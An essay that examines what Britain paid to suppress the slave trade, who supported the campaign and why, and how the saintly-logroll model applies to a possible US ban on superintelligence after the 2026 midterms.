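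If the squadron averaged eight ships from 1819 to 1834, fifteen until 1843, thirty until 1852 and twenty until 1865, the total is about 790 ship-years, a ship-year being one ship on patrol for one year. At £17,000 to £33,000 per ship-year, the patrols would have cost about £13 million to £26 million. Eltis's minimum is just below this range, and Sullivan's total is well above it, though he may be counting more than the cost of keeping ships on patrol. This calculation leaves out the other squadrons, the courts and the diplomacy, so the full cost of suppression could lie anywhere between Eltis's figure and Sullivan's. Even Sullivan's total is about a tenth of the British estimate.

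Sullivan's estimate that around 2,000 seamen died agrees with other counts of navy deaths. Kaufmann and Pape's wider total of 5,000 is less well supported, since they cite only two books for it, a 1929 history by William Law Mathieson and Phillip LeVeen's *British Slave Trade Suppression Policies* (1977).

### A defensible range

Direct spending on the suppression effort was probably between 0.05 and 0.2 percent of national income a year. Adding the indemnity gives a total of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 percent.

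The range for the total cost is much wider. A cautious estimate includes a fifth of the trade rows (0.26 percent), suppression at Kaufmann and Pape's figure (0.05), the lost customs revenue (0.08) and the lower sugar burden implied by Lord George Bentinck's figures (0.11). It leaves out the indemnity and comes to 0.5 percent. A generous estimate includes all eight rows in full and comes to just under 2 percent, though Sullivan's naval costs or the planters' lost profits could raise it slightly. A defensible range is therefore about 0.5 to 2 percent of national income a year. The lower half is more likely, because some of the lost trade must have been replaced.

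The first premise is therefore safer with the figure "between half a percent and 2 percent" than with "near 2 percent". The weak reading still holds at the low end of that range, because even half a percent a year for sixty years is a large loss. The uncertainty weakens the strong reading more, because a benchmark that might be four times too high is not much use as a measure.

The most reliable figures are for what taxpayers and consumers paid for the indemnity, the patrols and more expensive sugar. Even among these, Bentinck's estimate of the extra cost of sugar differs from Kaufmann and Pape's by a factor of more than two.

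## Whether Britain paid knowingly and for a moral reason

The benchmark argument's second premise is that Britain knew roughly what it was paying to end the slave trade and paid because the trade was wrong. The argument needs this premise because a country can lose a lot of money by mistake or while pursuing some other advantage, and neither would be much of a precedent for deliberately giving up the returns from AI.

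### Applying Kaufmann and Pape's definition

Kaufmann and Pape similarly worried that a small group could make everyone else bear the burden of its cause, which they would call a hijacking of the state. Their definition of costly international moral action therefore requires the main political groups, especially the policy's strongest supporters, to bear some of the harm it causes. The definition also requires a moral justification, net material harm to wealth, lives or security, and public awareness of that harm, though citizens need only a vague idea of its size.

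Many apparently generous policies fail the test of a moral motive because they also serve the country's own interests. Tied aid brings the donor business because the recipient has to spend it on the donor's goods. When the United States liberated occupied countries in the Second World War, it was also fighting for its own security. Part of the British campaign fails for the same reason, since most foreign slave ships before 1814 were enemy shipping.

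The rest of the campaign easily passes the test of moral justification. In 1806 the government even played down the moral case for its bill to close the slave trade to captured colonies. It presented the bill as a matter of national interest, because Britain would probably have to return those colonies to France and had no reason to build them up first. When the prime minister, Lord Grenville, was accused of using this argument to disguise abolition, he replied that if so he would be glad "not of the disguise, but of the abolition". The policy also did material harm, even if the true cost was only half a percent of national income a year.

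It is less clear whether the supporters paid their share. Most were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, and they came largely from the urban middle class. They paid taxes and bought sugar like everyone else, and some made goods for the African and West Indian markets. But most abolitionists opposed the £20 million indemnity because they believed nobody could rightfully own a person. Without it, the slave owners would have borne that loss alone. Parliament overruled the abolitionists, so they helped pay the indemnity through their taxes. In the 1840s most of them also defended the duties that kept sugar expensive, although they generally favoured free trade. Their support for duties that raised their own expenses is hard to reconcile with the view that they hijacked policy at other people's expense.

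### What Britons expected to lose

In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned Parliament to abolish the slave trade, even though they wrote that they expected to lose exports to Africa. John Wesley, the leader of the Methodists, had gone further in 1774, arguing that if no one but slaves could work the tropics, it would be better that "all those islands should remain uncultivated forever". In 1806, even voters in Liverpool, the centre of the British slave trade, replaced a member of Parliament famous for defending the West India planters with a supporter of abolition.

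A few examples like these can't show what most people thought, and voters choose their representatives for many reasons. Better evidence that Britain paid knowingly is that opponents of abolition publicised the costs at every stage. Kaufmann and Pape add that estimates by people with no stake usually overstated the costs. The cost was hard to miss by 1833, when the indemnity was forecast to require higher taxes for a decade.

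But abolitionist leaders usually played down the cost of each step they proposed. They had early hopes about other countries and the planters, and they also expected free workers to produce sugar as cheaply as slaves did. All of this proved wrong, but someone who signed a petition in 1792 might reasonably have believed it.

Forgone trade was the largest cost and the hardest to notice. Taxpayers could see the indemnity and shoppers could see the price of sugar, but nobody could see the cloth that Jamaica would have bought in 1850 if its planters had kept importing slaves, so Britons probably had a fair idea of the smaller costs but only a vague idea of the largest.

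That is enough for Kaufmann and Pape's definition but not for the strong reading, because people who did not know they were giving up 2 percent of national income have not shown that they would agree to it. Voters asked to forgo AI would be in a different position, because companies and forecasters publish large estimates of the gains in advance.

### One long bill or several short ones

Britain's sixty years of costs came from a series of decisions, not a single commitment in 1807. Parliament abolished the trade, then emancipated the slaves, then enlarged the patrols, and it could have stopped at each point. The later decisions are better evidence of the costs Britain would knowingly bear, because the early hopes had failed by then.

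According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, a speaker reminded the Commons in 1848 that even the abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton had estimated that suppression cost £15 million while the number of slaves shipped rose. Two years later William Hutt, the member for Gateshead, moved that Britain negotiate its release from the treaties that required it to keep a squadron off Africa. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* for 19 March 1850, he said the system cost £700,000 a year, had already cost £25 million, and occupied a quarter of the navy's ships at sea. Meanwhile the number of slaves leaving Africa had risen from about 30,000 in 1842 to 84,000 in 1847.

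Hutt wanted to end the patrols, so he had reason to make them look expensive. His yearly figure is plausible, since it comes to about £17,500 for each of the forty or so ships he counted in African and American waters. His total looks too high, because the African squadron had been much smaller for most of the previous thirty years. At £17,000 to £33,000 a ship, its patrols up to 1850 would have cost about £7 million to £15 million. So if members were misled about the naval cost, they probably overestimated it.

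They also knew that the policy was not working well. Hutt quoted an 1839 letter in which Lord John Russell, then colonial secretary, wrote that even the whole navy could scarcely suppress the trade. Russell, now prime minister and defending the squadron, admitted to the House that the existing means would never suppress the trade completely. The House still voted to keep the squadron, by 232 to 154.

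The argument was still going on in 1858. Hansard's *The Slave Trade Resolution* records a critic telling the Commons that the slave trade to Cuba had never been more active. It also records that Hutt refused to accept that week's vote as the real feeling of the House and promised to raise the matter again in the next session. Critics therefore kept reminding Parliament of the cost long after paying it might have become a habit.

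These votes are the best-documented decision to go on paying, but they concerned only the patrols, which were one of the smaller costs. Even on Hutt's figures, the patrols cost about 0.2 percent of national income at its 1833 level, or roughly a ninth of the British estimate. Bringing the ships home would not have helped British sugar production, and Russell thought it would make matters worse by letting Brazil import more slaves. Britain would have had to restore slavery, as France did in 1802, to recover most of what the colonies had lost.

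In 1846 Parliament did vote to remove one large, visible cost by equalising the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. The high duties on foreign sugar had probably been taking more than 1 percent of national income from consumers. Absell describes how opponents predicted that the change would entrench slavery abroad while Britain was fighting the slave trade. Supporters promised cheaper sugar for the working class. Demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba, which supported the opponents' prediction.

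Baillie, who seconded Hutt's motion in 1850, said that with this act the government had in effect declared that it had paid enough for its philanthropy. He compared Britain to a receiver of stolen goods who keeps a shop to look respectable, and the squadron to the shop.

This was an unfair description of a country that still had thousands of men on an unhealthy coast, but Baillie was right that Britain had become selective about which costs it would bear. It is more accurate to say that Britain accepted a series of smaller costs, some of them hard to cancel, than that it chose a single cost of 1.78 percent a year. This seriously weakens the strong reading, since no British voter or politician ever approved the total.

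### Was there a hidden interest?

Historians still disagree about why Britain acted. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade* (2026), James Walvin points to economic factors and Gelien Matthews to the revolutionary conduct of enslaved people. The sugar colonies were still prospering in 1807, so their decline is a poor explanation for abolishing the trade that year. Slave resistance probably hastened emancipation. After the Jamaican revolt of 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public. But the danger of revolt in Jamaica does not explain why Britain spent decades chasing slave ships bound for Brazil.

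The patrols were probably not the cover for controlling the seas that French and American critics suspected at the time. The West African bases lay thousands of miles from the important sea routes and had almost no other use, and as late as 1849–50 senior admirals complained that the squadron was taking resources from more important work. The patrols also lost Britain an ally, because French anger at British searches helped to keep the two countries apart after 1841. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this contributed to the Crimean War by pushing Britain towards Russia and encouraging the tsar to misjudge which side Britain would take. That argument relies on a long chain of causes, and a policy's bad results don't show that its motives were pure. The admirals' complaints are more persuasive, because they would surely have welcomed a scheme to extend British naval power.

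A second suspicion is that Britain, having given up slaves itself, wanted to deprive its competitors of them. Kaufmann and Pape reply that this would have raised the price of sugar and other tropical goods for most Britons, and that the planters who stood to gain had no political influence by the late 1830s. The debate of 1850 shows that their reply is slightly overstated. Baillie said that some West India members supported the squadron because it made slaves more expensive for their rivals. Russell himself argued that the West Indian colonies could not survive competition from Brazil if it had unlimited slaves.

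But the planters' votes probably did not decide the matter. Estimates of their firm supporters in the Commons in 1833 range from twelve to nineteen. If nineteen members had switched sides in 1850, the government's majority of 78 would have fallen to 40.

National prestige is harder to dismiss as a motive. Blackburn writes that after the humiliation of losing America, reformers in the ruling class came to see abolition as a fitting goal for the empire. By 1807 they knew that the United States would probably ban slave imports the following year, and they did not want the Americans to get the credit. Prestige was still a motive in 1850, when Russell quoted Sir Charles Hotham, a former commander of the squadron, who thought that withdrawing it without a substitute would injure the country's honour.

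Still, Britain could gain honour from suppressing the slave trade only if people at home or abroad thought the trade was wrong. Honour is not a material interest under Kaufmann and Pape's definition, so wanting it would not disqualify the British case, though it would make the motive less selfless than some later admirers suppose.

### What the manufacturers had to lose

The campaign against slavery grew alongside the Industrial Revolution, and historians have long suspected a connection. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) tested this with about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Industrial parishes differed from rural ones in many ways, so a simple comparison would prove little. Figueroa and Fouka therefore used coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would develop. They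 found that those parishes petitioned more as British industry grew.

Figueroa and Fouka then looked at individuals and found that manufacturers were the largest group among the signatories they could identify on an 1806 Manchester petition, and tended to sign earlier than others. Among prominent men of the period, manufacturers were more likely than other social and economic groups to join the anti-slavery society, and they gave it more money. Only being a Quaker predicted membership more strongly.

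In the parliamentary votes of 1833, members with industrial interests favoured lower compensation for slave owners and better conditions for apprentices, even after allowing for their politics, religion, education, class and constituency. Industrialists had the weakest links to slavery. Only one manufacturer in Parliament was connected to colonial plantations, while 30 percent of merchants in Parliament, 15 percent of the gentry and 7 percent of members with noble titles had links to slave ownership.

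Those links don't explain everything. They would have made the merchants the strongest opponents of emancipation and left the nobles fairly relaxed about it, but the merchants were more or less neutral and the nobles leaned against it, though not by a statistically significant margin. Figueroa and Fouka think that values explain the difference. In parliamentary speeches, they counted words associated with "universalist" morality, which stresses fairness and avoiding harm, and with "communal" morality, which stresses loyalty and authority. Industrialists used more universalist language than others, even when not talking about slavery, and nobles used less. Support for free trade did not explain the votes, and members with textile interests voted no differently.

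Values mattered, but they had the most effect among people who had little to lose. This complicates using Britain as a precedent for AI, because it suggests that a moral cause is most likely to succeed when its leading supporters can afford it.

The finding has limits. Figueroa and Fouka measured direct links to slavery, whereas Kaufmann and Pape's table includes lost exports to West Africa and the West Indies, many of which British manufacturers had made. The manufacturers may therefore have had more to lose than their lack of plantations suggests. A vote for lower compensation was also a vote to spend less of the taxpayers' money, so the votes on apprenticeship are better evidence of conscience. And all the votes Figueroa and Fouka studied were about slavery in Britain's own colonies, not the long effort to stop other countries' slave trading.

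### Conscience and party in the votes on the squadron

For *The Long Campaign* (2025), the economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan assembled archival data on the British navy's patrols against the slave trade and examined the parliamentary votes on ending them. According to Marginal Revolution, the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly at best, and Brazil's own 1850 law against it had much more effect. Britain gained no direct economic benefit from the patrols. Gwee and Tan found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main factor explaining support for the patrols in those votes.

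This is the most direct statistical evidence that Britain persisted for moral reasons, but votes in Parliament also reflect party discipline. The Spectator's *News of the Week* for 23 March 1850 complained that Russell had turned Hutt's motion into a vote of confidence. It reported that on the morning of the debate he called about 160 Liberal members to Downing Street and told them he would resign if the motion passed. One of them, Charles Lushington, stayed away from the vote because he feared a government opposed to free trade would take over. Russell would have lost if just forty members had changed sides, so his threat may well have saved the squadron.

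The Spectator despised the squadron, so its opinion of Russell's motives is not worth much, but it struggled to find a selfish one. Withdrawing the ships would have saved enough money to abolish some unpopular tax. The anti-slavery party, it said, had lost much of its power and mostly opposed armed suppression anyway. If that is right, Russell risked his government for a policy that would win him few votes, which suggests conviction or stubbornness. The party's weakness would also count against Kaufmann and Pape's view that pressure from anti-slavery voters kept the campaign going.

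Not everyone who voted with the government did so to keep Russell in office. Sir Robert Inglis, a staunch Tory, voted to keep the squadron and can hardly have been worried about the survival of a Liberal ministry.

Another difficulty is that both sides made moral arguments. The navy could seize a ship for carrying more water casks than its crew needed, since that suggested it was about to load slaves. Baillie told the House that slavers therefore sailed with too few casks, and that captives died of thirst. The future prime minister William Gladstone voted for Hutt's motion after arguing that the patrols increased the suffering they were meant to prevent. John Bright, a Quaker, voted for it too. Some members who wanted to stop paying may have cared about the slaves as much as those who wanted to continue.

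### Fear for England

Near the end of his speech in 1850, Russell told the House that the country had enjoyed great mercies from God in the past year, and that it would have no right to expect them to continue if it now let the slave trade go free. Abolitionists had been making the same argument for more than seventy years.

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery was wrong because it violated the right to liberty, but almost nobody did anything about it. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for distant strangers was not enough to make people accept serious losses. In their view, the abolitionists acted above all out of fear that God would punish England for its sins. Many saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as the first sign of this punishment, which may explain why the movement did not take off until the 1780s.

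A Quaker pamphlet published that year read, "can it be expected that this great iniquity will go unpunished?" In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why a country with such good institutions faced war and possible revolution, and traced God's anger to Africa and the West Indies. Buxton warned the Commons in 1832 that slavery would bring a civil war in the colonies, and that Heaven would favour the slaves. The same fear could justify interfering abroad. In 1851 the Unitarian Russell Lant Carpenter argued, "Either we must endeavor to reform America, or America will corrupt us".

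Dissenters also saw slavery as part of what was wrong at home. The Church of England, which denied them many rights, owned two slave plantations in Barbados, and colonial authorities persecuted Dissenting missionaries. The Dissenters wanted to save the slaves' souls but had little respect for African cultures, and Kaufmann and Pape call the Dissenters' programme cultural imperialism.

Most of this evidence comes from sermons, pamphlets and speeches meant to persuade. An abolitionist moved by pity might still have warned of God's anger because that was more likely to persuade others. Figueroa and Fouka's results suggest that not everyone in the movement thought alike. The industrialists in Parliament stood out for their language of harm and fairness, while members from Dissenting churches used more words about purity and sin. The Sheffield cutlers also gave the trade's inhumanity as their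 reason. But if the leaders chose the argument about divine punishment for its effect, they must have thought Britons would pay more readily to save themselves than to save Africans.

The punishments they had in mind included material harms such as military defeat, revolution and the loss of colonies. Someone who expected these could see abolition as a small expense to protect the country. Britain still meets Kaufmann and Pape's definition, because its citizens did end up poorer and the feared divine punishment does not count as a loss avoided. But it is a weaker counterexample to the rule that states act only in their own interest, since many of abolition's strongest advocates believed that England's survival depended on it.

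Abolition may therefore be a better precedent for AI, because supporters of a ban on superintelligence also think they are protecting themselves. The abolitionists could not prove that the danger they feared was real or say how likely it was, while their opponents could put figures on what abolition would cost.

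## How a committed minority made Britain pay, and whether one could do so over AI

The third premise of the benchmark argument is that the political conditions behind Britain's campaign can recur. Many Britons disliked slavery, but those who put ending it ahead of everything else were never close to a majority in Parliament or among voters. Kaufmann and Pape devised the idea of the saintly logroll to explain how this minority got its way.

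### How a saintly logroll works

In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes, as when members from farming districts vote for a new harbour and coastal members vote for farm subsidies in return. The strictest abolitionists in Parliament, whom opponents mocked as "the Saints", could not bargain like this. They refused to compromise on slavery, and they agreed on so little else that they could not promise their votes on other issues. A party that took up their programme therefore accepted all its costs and gained only respectability and perhaps some goodwill from abolitionist voters.

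Kaufmann and Pape name three conditions that make such a one-sided deal more likely. The first is that the ruling party fears losing power. The second is that supporting the cause makes the party look more legitimate, especially if it answers an existing complaint about the party. The third is that the minority can work with more than one major party, since no party needs to court voters who have nowhere else to go. They think the American anti-abortion movement has the numbers and the commitment but doesn't meet the third condition. To meet it, the movement would need Democrats who preferred working with it to working with moderate Republicans.

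They also think a costly moral cause does better when it doesn't disturb the balance of wealth and power at home. This helped the British abolitionists a great deal, and it is probably where AI differs most from the slave trade.

### Abolition in 1807

William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, could count on about thirty members of the House of Commons, fewer than one in twenty. The West India interest, the planters and the merchants and shippers who traded with the sugar colonies, had between twenty and thirty-six. Hardly any other members were firmly committed to either side.

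Outside Parliament the cause was much more popular. In 1791 and 1792 abolitionists collected about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of all adult men. People noticed at the time that more men had signed than had elected the Parliament. The Tories, the conservative party that governed almost continuously from 1784 to 1830, could ignore such demands for a while. But Prime Minister William Pitt warned in 1795 that blocking every reform might lead to revolution.

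Abolition was the easiest reform to concede. The king opposed equal rights for Catholics, and conservatives expected that giving more people the vote would lead to further demands. Ending the slave trade would hurt a fairly small group of planters and merchants, and most of its effects would be overseas.

Even so, abolition took another fifteen years, largely because of France. The French revolutionaries abolished slavery and British republicans admired them for it, so conservatives came to associate the cause with revolution. Abolition bills failed narrowly in the Commons six times between 1795 and 1805. But Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, which let abolitionists present their cause as proof of Britain's moral superiority over its enemy. Pitt died in January 1806, and a coalition determined to pass abolition took office. Parliament ended the trade the following year.

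The model explains only part of this. A need for legitimacy may explain why so few conservatives fought hard for the slave trade, but abolition also required a change of government, which came about by chance because a prime minister died. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the abolitionists' success partly to luck in the coalitions available to them.

### Emancipation in 1833

By the 1830s the minority had voting power as well as petitions. An economic depression and widespread unrest helped bring the Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two aristocratic parties, to power in 1830. Their Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class townspeople, among whom Protestant Dissenters were especially numerous. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 6 percent of adults in the mid-1830s, but all Dissenters together made up an estimated 21 percent of voters after the act.

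In the elections of 1830 and 1832, Dissenters favoured the Whigs by margins between 70–30 and 97–3 wherever historians can identify their votes. The Wesleyan Methodists were the most valuable of these voters. They made up a little over 8 percent of the electorate and usually leaned conservative, but in the early 1830s they voted mainly on slavery.

Abolitionists organised to use this power. According to the historian Richard Huzzey's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation*, radicals calling themselves the Agency Society broke with their cautious leaders in the summer of 1832 to campaign harder against pro-slavery members of Parliament. An anti-slavery journal listed candidates nationwide who had pledged to vote for emancipation and those it called "irredeemable". Between 140 and 200 of the pledged candidates won, making up 21 to 30 percent of the Commons. The West India interest's firm supporters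 there fell from between 35 and 56 in the mid-1820s to between 12 and 19.

The new government still delayed. Thomas Fowell Buxton, Wilberforce's successor, had to threaten to introduce his own motion before ministers would set a date for a bill. In May 1833 abolitionists delivered more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. By one count 95 percent of Methodists signed. Parliament then passed a bill to end slavery in the colonies, but the abolitionists could not keep out the £20 million indemnity, which most of them opposed. Most members of Parliament, Whigs included, still came from the upper classes and did not want to set a precedent for taking property without paying for it.

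### Keeping the campaign going after 1835

Kaufmann and Pape argue that Dissenters' votes also sustained the long campaign against other countries' slave trading. Dissenters made up 21 percent of the electorate, while the gap between the two main parties' shares of the national vote ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so no government could safely offend them.

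The argument is much stronger for the close elections. A voter who switches parties changes the gap by two votes, so closing a 4-point gap takes 2 percent of voters, or about a tenth of the Dissenters, while closing a 16-point gap takes 8 percent, or nearly two-fifths of the Dissenters. A tenth might well have switched over slavery, but two-fifths is harder to believe because most Dissenters also supported free trade and other Whig causes. Still, for most of the period nobody was organising voters against the campaign, so even a small risk of losing Dissenters was a reason to continue it.

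Huzzey gives the organised movement less credit. He writes that abolitionists never again campaigned on the scale they had against apprenticeship in 1838. Slavery in British colonies had been a simple target because Parliament could abolish it. It was much less obvious how to make Brazil stop importing slaves, or what to petition for when the government already opposed slavery. From 1842, petitions no longer triggered a debate in Parliament. Huzzey thinks anti-slavery feeling remained strong but no longer belonged to any one group.

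By then the policy also had its own officials. The Foreign Office had run a Slave Trade Department since 1821, and a committed abolitionist held senior posts in the Colonial Office until 1847. A ban on AI might likewise outlast public concern if it created an agency whose staff believed in it.

### Why it took a war in the United States

American abolitionists made much the same moral case as the British and exchanged literature, visitors and advice with them. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that no amount of outside help could have made up for the strength of the American abolitionists' opponents. American slave owners were far richer and more powerful than the West India planters and had the support of the southern churches.

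The Constitution also protected them, because ending slavery nationwide required an amendment ratified by three-quarters of the states. By 1850 there were fifteen slave states, enough to block an amendment even in today's union of fifty. In Britain a determined majority in the Commons could usually prevail, and by 1833 the planters' firm supporters held less than 3 percent of its seats.

Public opinion also differed between the two countries, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the slave owners' power. But it is a serious warning about generalising from Britain. The British logroll succeeded against an interest that was economically valuable but politically weak. In the other country the interest was also politically strong, and the moral minority did not get its way through ordinary politics.

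### The fight over cheap sugar

The British minority reached the limit of its influence on the issue of sugar prices. After emancipation, the duties on foreign sugar cost consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year. For a United Kingdom of about 27 million people, that was roughly four shillings each, or £1 a year for a family of five, at a time when a farm labourer earned about 10 shillings a week. Poor families bought less sugar than rich ones, but they would have noticed the price.

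In 1841 Lord Melbourne's Whig government proposed to end the preferential duties on grain, timber and sugar. Most abolitionists favoured free trade but opposed this plan, because they believed that admitting slave-grown sugar would be wrong in itself and would increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Ministers tried and failed to keep the debate on trade and the budget. Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, took the abolitionists' side, thirty-three Whig members deserted the government, and it fell. Peel also had other reasons to oppose the plan, since his party included landowners who wanted to keep the duty on grain, but a saintly logroll does not require allies to share the abolitionists' moral motives.

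The victory lasted five years. In 1846 Peel split his own party by repealing the duties on grain, and the next government, under Lord John Russell, passed the act that equalised the sugar duties. Kaufmann and Pape call this the only time that a mass movement worked against the abolitionists. Wilberforce's son Samuel, a bishop, objected in a pamphlet titled *Cheap Sugar Means Cheap Slaves*. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, only slightly fewer than at the peak in the 1780s, which Kaufmann and Pape attribute largely to the change in the duties.

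Huzzey argues in *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (2010) that both sides of the debate over slave-grown sugar opposed slavery but disagreed about how it would end. Some believed that free workers were more productive than slaves, so slavery would lose in open competition. Others accepted that slavery was profitable and expected punishment to come from outside the market. People who held the first view could therefore vote for cheap sugar without giving up their opposition to slavery.

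The voting lists for 1850 give this some support. Huzzey looked at the members who voted on both the sugar duties and keeping the African squadron. Of the 199 who favoured free trade in sugar, 155 also voted for the squadron, as did 45 of the 132 who wanted to protect colonial sugar. Both cheap sugar and the patrols were government policy, so party loyalty must explain much of the pattern. Still, most of the members who wanted to let in slave-grown sugar were also willing to pay for ships to stop the slave trade. They voted to remove the large cost of protecting colonial sugar, which every household could see, and to keep the small cost of the patrols, which taxpayers hardly noticed.

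The sugar duties count against the strong reading. They cost a little over 1 percent of national income, and British consumers put up with them for eleven years before Parliament gave way. Most of the other losses in Kaufmann and Pape's table were forgone sales, which consumers didn't pay for directly. One episode can't establish a general limit, especially since harvests were poor and food was expensive in 1846. Still, the best evidence suggests that the visible cost the public would accept was closer to 1 percent of national income for a decade than to 2 percent for sixty years.

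### An insecure party and an angry public

The most direct American test of whether a government would forgo advanced AI is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

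Kaufmann and Pape's first condition, an insecure ruling party, now clearly holds. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the November midterms. The morning after, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Hashim expects Republicans to be more willing to defy President Trump after such a defeat.

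But Trump stays in office and would have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each house overrode him. In September he answered calls for a slowdown by writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Democrats also may not stay united. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that many types of Democrats won, with little consensus among them.

The second condition, that the cause offers legitimacy, also looks promising. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports polling in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opposing the AI companies lets a politician side with the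 public against a rich and unpopular industry.

In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think AI adds to wider worries about corruption, lost jobs and electricity bills. This fits Kaufmann and Pape's view that a costly moral cause does best as part of a larger programme of reform at home. The Dissenters saw slavery as one of the abuses of a corrupt ruling class.

Yet a party can gain legitimacy over AI without banning anything. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and compulsory testing, and thinks limits on data centres are possible. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, supports a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". In 1807 conservatives accepted abolition partly because it was the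 smallest concession that would satisfy the public. Over AI the smallest such concession is probably testing, which would help a government avoid other demands, including a ban on superintelligence.

### How committed the minority is

On the third condition, opponents of superintelligence are well placed to work with either party. In September, Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Seventeen percent of Trump voters think it "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity, as do 17 percent of Harris voters. The anti-abortion activists Kaufmann and Pape discuss have never been spread so evenly across the two parties.

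They lack a large group of people who vote on the issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. If all of those voters switched parties, the gap between the parties would move by at most one percentage point. The Wesleyan Methodists alone made up at least sixteen times as large a share of the British electorate. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign network Public First, replies that politicians build support by combining small groups of people who feel strongly about something. That can work in close races, but so far very few people feel strongly enough about AI to base their vote on it.

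Churches supplied the British movement with its voters, and they might do the same for a movement over AI. Lord Hunt, a British Labour peer who called in Transformer for a moratorium, lists faith leaders among those who have demanded a prohibition on superintelligence. Signatures from religious leaders are a start, but the Anti-Slavery Society had 1,300 local societies behind it by 1831. Congregations show little sign yet of petitioning over AI as the Methodists did over slavery.

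Hunt also writes that Britain would not have to sacrifice growth, because it could regulate only the most powerful models and let useful applications flourish. He may be right, but abolitionist leaders made similar promises about each step they proposed, and the cost was usually higher than they had said.

So it matters how much voters would pay, which questions about danger don't measure. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still object to losing a job or part of a pension to prevent it. A better poll would include a price. Matching the British estimate would cost the United States about $570 billion a year, or more than $4,000 per household, and support for a ban would presumably fall if the question included that figure. The ballot measures are slightly better evidence, because they had real consequences. But a town that turns away a data centre gives up some tax revenue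 and construction work, may avoid higher electricity bills, and can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere.

### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry tried to make politicians afraid of regulating it, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the donors who gave the network about $100 million. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, spent money on the other side.

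The industry got little for its money. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The AI groups had already become wary of close contests before the election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network raised no new money in the third quarter.

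It is less clear that the safety groups won. Hashim writes that they "won big", but Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either camp lost, as one would expect in a bad year for the party. The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, though the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

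Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* both attribute the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI or data centres. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Polls on voters' main concerns support Hashim's view, but candidates evidently thought AI was worth advertising on. In almost half of the key battleground races, the House Democrats' campaign committee included AI or data centres in its suggested messages.

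The midterms therefore suggest that the industry can't buy elections as easily as many people feared. They are much weaker evidence about support for a ban, because most of the winners never proposed one. Even Public First wants stronger safeguards rather than a ban, and a network backed by Anthropic is unlikely to campaign to end Anthropic's main line of research.

### The AI industry compared with the planters

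Economically, the AI industry is already at least as large an opponent as the planters were. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic floated on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, which is about 4 percent of a year's US national income. Britain's whole indemnity to slave owners was 5.6 percent of a year's national income, although it probably covered only part of their losses. Together, the other AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies are worth much more than Anthropic.

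Ownership is also far more widely spread today. The 1833 act took property from tens of thousands of slave owners, whereas tens of millions of Americans own shares in technology companies, often through pension funds, and a ban would make many of them poorer.

The loss of future income from AI would also show up immediately in the stock market, whereas Britain's lost exports were never visible. Share prices already include the profits investors expect from AI, so they would fall as soon as a ban looked likely. Irwin and colleagues report that technology shares dropped after the midterms on fears that Democrats would slow the construction of data centres. To someone close to retirement, a ban might feel more like the sugar duties than the lost African trade.

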